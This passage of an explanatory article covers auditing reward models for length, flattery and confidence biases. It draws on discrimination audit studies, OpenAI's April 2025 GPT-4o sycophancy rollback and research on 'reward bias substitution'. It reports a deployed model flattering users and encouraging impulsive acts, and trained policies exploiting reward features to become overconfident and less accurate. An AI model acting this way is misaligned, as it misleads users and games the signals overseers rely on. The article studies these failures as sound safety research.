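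Auditors should choose the standard before they see any scores. Otherwise, they could probably find one among the four that makes a given result look bad. Checking a sample of pairs against a second standard shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of standard.

### Taste-based and statistical preferences

Economists distinguish two reasons an employer might favour one group. In *taste-based discrimination*, the employer dislikes dealing with the other group, regardless of ability. In *statistical discrimination*, the employer uses group membership to guess abilities that the application doesn't show.

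A reward model's preference for length could resemble a statistical guess about quality or a taste. Suppose the longer answer won in 70 percent of the training pairs because people who wrote more also tended to know more. A model that could detect only length would minimise its loss by scoring the longer answer 0.85 points higher, which corresponds to a 70 percent probability of winning. That lead is a statistical guess about quality. If the model can already distinguish good answers from bad ones and still adds points for length, the extra points are more like a taste.

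An auditor can look for the difference by comparing questions on which the reward model reliably identifies the right answer with questions on which it doesn't. A statistical preference should shrink when quality is easy to detect. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets of questions will also differ in other ways.

The distinction makes little legal difference for employers. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) explain in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* that both kinds of discrimination typically involve treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, which the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits. Federal guidelines forbid hiring decisions based on "stereotypes and assumptions about a person's race", among other characteristics. An employer therefore can't defend a racial preference by showing that it predicts productivity on average. Researchers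 can also measure unequal treatment without establishing the motive.

No such rule applies to text. A short answer has no right to equal treatment, and length can be part of what makes an answer good. Whether a statistical preference is acceptable depends on what the scores are used for. If a developer uses them once to rank existing answers, guessing quality from length may improve the ranking. But a policy in training can make its answers longer without making them more informative, and as it does, length stops predicting quality. A statistical preference for length is therefore a more serious fault in a reward model used for training than in one used only for ranking.

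### Averages that hide opposite effects

An average effect of 0.4 points could mean that padding adds 0.4 points on every prompt, or that it adds 2 points on a fifth of prompts and nothing on the rest. Subtracting 0.4 points from every padded answer would remove the bias in the first case, but in the second it would leave a 1.6-point bonus on the affected prompts and create a 0.4-point penalty on the rest.

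Kline and colleagues designed their résumé study to detect this kind of concentration. They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US employers, for up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Distinctively black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average. Adjusted for sampling error, the gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies that black applicants lost.

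Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Male and female applicants were equally likely to receive a reply on average, so a study that reported only that result would have found no sex discrimination. But the gap between men and women had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies, because some favoured men and others favoured women. In a reward model audit, preferences can cancel out across kinds of prompt in the same way. Wang and colleagues' Skywork model, which strongly favoured lists only in how-to guides, is a mild example of such variation.

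Some variation between kinds of prompt will always appear by chance, because each estimate rests on a limited number of pairs. The auditor can subtract this part:

$$\text{true variance} \approx \text{variance of the estimates} - \text{average squared standard error}$$

If the estimated effects for 20 kinds of prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the standard deviation of the true effects is about $\sqrt{0.25-0.09} = 0.4$.

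Establishing where a bias occurs is harder than showing that it varies. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against black applicants, using a rule that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5 percent. Under the same rule, they identified only one company that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women, although the overall spread across companies implies that both kinds exist. An auditor may likewise have good evidence that the effect of flattery varies across prompts, but too few pairs to identify the prompts responsible.

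### From average treatment to what training finds

Heckman (1998) argued in *Detecting Discrimination* that audit studies of employers measure the wrong average for another reason. They measure how the average company treats applicants, but the level of discrimination in the market depends on the companies at the margin. If 30 out of 100 companies refuse to hire black workers, but those workers can easily find equally good jobs at the other 70, the refusals may have little effect on their wages.

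The argument assumes that workers know which companies to avoid, that the other companies have enough jobs, and that searching takes little time or money. It also concerns the market as a whole. A company that rejects someone because of race has still discriminated, even if that person soon finds work elsewhere.

For reward models, the gap between the audit and the outcome often runs the other way. Workers have reason to move away from companies that treat them badly, so the market may contain less discrimination than the audit suggests. Training moves a policy *towards* whatever scores well, so it can magnify a small bias. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, the new policy $\pi$ is related to the starting policy $\pi_0$ by

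$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. A feature that adds $\tau$ points to otherwise equal responses has its odds multiplied by $e^{\tau/\beta}$. For an opening compliment worth 0.2 points, this gives:

| Responses with the compliment before training | After training with $\beta = 0.1$ | After training with $\beta = 0.05$ |
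|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 28 percent | 74 percent |
| 1 in a million | 7 in a million | 55 in a million |

The audit result is the same in every cell, but how common compliments become depends on the penalty and on how often the starting policy already gives them. A bias towards something the policy almost never writes, such as triple spaces between words, may never show up in its answers. Wang and colleagues caution that a policy won't necessarily learn the biases they found.

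The table also assumes that a compliment is always worth 0.2 points. Training can produce responses far longer or more flattering than any in the audit, and the reward model may score those differently.

A reward model's accuracy on a general benchmark is also an imperfect guide to how well language models trained on its choices perform. Shinoda and colleagues used several reward models to pick the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained two language models on those choices. A reward model with 70 billion parameters was 96.6 percent accurate on RewardBench, and the much smaller FsfairX was 86.7 percent accurate. Yet the language models trained on the larger model's choices had win rates between 0.1 points lower and 3.7 points higher than those trained on FsfairX's choices, depending on the language model and on whether the comparison adjusted for length.

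### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

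Developers often combine several reward signals, so an audit of one cannot predict the behaviour of a policy trained on all of them. Suppose the main signal takes 0.5 points from a flattering answer and the user-feedback signal adds 1 point. With weights of 80 and 20 percent, the flattering answer loses 0.2 points overall. With weights of 60 and 40 percent, it gains 0.1. If the developer adds the signals together, an auditor can make this calculation from mean score differences but not from preference rates.

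The case is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It also doesn't mention a paired audit of the new signal, so we can't tell whether one would have given a warning.

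The standards for judging flattery also conflicted. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. But some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, and the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. No test required before release specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and later called that the wrong decision.

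### When a fix moves the bias elsewhere

A developer who finds a length bias can subtract it from the score and repeat the audit. Passing the second audit shows that the corrected scores no longer favour length on those responses. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a policy trained on the corrected scores may exploit some other feature. They call this *reward bias substitution*.

They define a *single-axis mitigation* as any change that reduces a reward model's reliance on one feature, as measured on the audit's responses. The simplest version is

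$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g\,\phi(x,y)$$

where $\phi$ measures the feature, such as length, and $g$ is how steeply the score rises with it in a regression that includes the other features. To judge the fix, they compare a policy trained on $r$ with one trained on $r'$. The outcome depends on whether true quality changed and whether any *other* feature that should not affect quality changed:

| True quality of the policy's answers | Other irrelevant features unchanged | Another irrelevant feature changed |
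|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful fix | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No practical effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The definition of "substitution" counts changes in either direction, so it includes cases where another unwanted feature becomes less common. For a practical decision, the direction of the change matters as much as whether it counts as substitution.

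### Why audit scores cannot identify the outcome

The paper proves that no score calculated on the audit's responses can reliably distinguish a successful fix from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. The example below adapts the proof by naming its three features.

Suppose that a reward model scores an answer by adding up its length, confidence and accuracy, but true quality depends only on accuracy. The three are unrelated in the audit's responses. The developer then removes length from the score, leaving confidence plus accuracy. These facts determine every number the audit can produce, including correlations, preference rates and agreement with true quality.

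Now the developer trains a policy from one of four starting points. Each produces answers with the same average length, confidence and accuracy, but the features go together differently. In some, confident answers tend to be short because hedging takes extra words. Rewarding length had then been holding confidence down, so removing that reward lets confidence rise. With each feature measured in standard deviations and $\beta = 1$, the fix has these effects:

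| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful fix |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit is identical in all four rows, because the starting policy affects neither the audit's responses nor their scores. More features, more responses or perfect knowledge of quality would not help.

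The result depends on auditing responses that did not come from the starting policy. An auditor who has samples from that policy and knows $\beta$ can weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what training would produce. This works poorly when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces, since the sample will contain few or none of them.

Audits also keep some value as predictors despite the proof. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of error. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the results under best-of-N sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Correlations of this size are useful for choosing among reward models, but an individual fix could easily fail.

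### Testing fixes under optimisation

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a Skywork V2 reward model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens in a response. They repeated each setting with four random seeds and tested the policies on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and trivia questions with free-form answers (TriviaQA):

| Points subtracted per 100 tokens | Average length in tokens | Stated confidence | Trivia accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy |
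|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 81% | 56% | 60% |
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

With the strongest penalty, the policy wrote shorter answers, became slightly more confident and got far more trivia questions wrong. The researchers classify this as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length, but the fall in accuracy is the clearer finding. The gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. The accuracy estimate is imprecise, though, with a 95 percent interval from 29 to 52 percent.

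The penalty may not have corrected a length bias, either. Without it, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, although a 256-token limit may have hidden a stronger tendency. The strongest penalty pushed answers well below their original length. The experiment therefore shows that strong pressure to be brief can do damage, but it doesn't establish that removing a bias does. It used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and did not directly test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change.

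Sycophancy did not change significantly, although a length penalty could favour responses that endorse a person's behaviour. In a separate analysis of 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the endorsing responses were about 125 characters shorter.

The same paper tests two published corrections for length bias on five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 answers. One correction estimates how scores rise with length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. On general prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The correlation across prompts is a poor guide to the correlation within them because each prompt's scores include an undetermined constant.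 The correction improved the chosen answers for two reward models and made them worse for two others, with win rates always less than two points from even.

The other correction, from *One Bias After Another*, reduced the within-prompt correlation for all five models and improved the chosen answers for four of them. Three researchers worked on both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

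A benchmark of fixed responses can still expose some failures. Shinoda and colleagues applied the same trend-subtracting correction to FsfairX and tested it on RM-Bench. Accuracy fell from 88.4 to 59.6 percent when the correct response had the more elaborate style, and rose from 49.8 to 80.1 percent when the wrong one did. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent, so only the separate results showed that the correction had reversed the influence of style.

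Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of bias correction, and none reported enough to establish that its fix worked. Thirteen never measured the quality of a trained policy's answers. Another twelve found that quality improved, but did not track enough other features to rule out that one bias had replaced another. Bharadwaj and colleagues likewise measured their retrained reward models but not policies trained with them.

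The missing test is to compare the answers produced with the reward model before and after the fix, using either best-of-N or a short training run. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring quality along with at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two different starting policies. The judge of quality should not rely on the same criteria as the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend publishing the spread of the scores before and after the fix. A fix that halves every score leaves all rankings and preference rates unchanged, but in the formula for the trained policy it has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

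### What an audit report should disclose

Readers of an audit need enough detail to see which conclusions it supports. For the padding audit, the disclosures might look like this, with invented results:

| Disclosure | Example |
|---|---|
| The edit | Repeats existing points in 80 to 120 extra words, with no new claims |
| The standard, and when the auditor chose it | Three readers per pair, chosen before scoring; they preferred the padded version in 30 percent of pairs |
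| Effects by kind of prompt, with their spread | +1.1 points for advice, 0.0 for code, −0.3 for mathematics |
| Source of the responses | 600 answers from the policy that the developer plans to train |
| Role of the reward model | Provides 70 percent of the training reward; the auditor did not test the other signals |
| Results under optimisation | Choosing the best of 16 answers raises average length by 22 percent |
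| Other features before and after a fix | Length, stated confidence, agreement with mistaken users and accuracy, measured in the chosen answers |
| Spread of scores before and after a fix | Standard deviation within prompts of 0.9, then 0.7 |
| Untested conditions | Answers over 500 words and other starting policies |

An auditor who hasn't tested the reward model under optimisation should say so and limit the claim to the responses in the audit. Even after such a test, Lamparth and colleagues advise claiming only that no substitution occurred among the measured features, since a policy could still be exploiting an unmeasured one.
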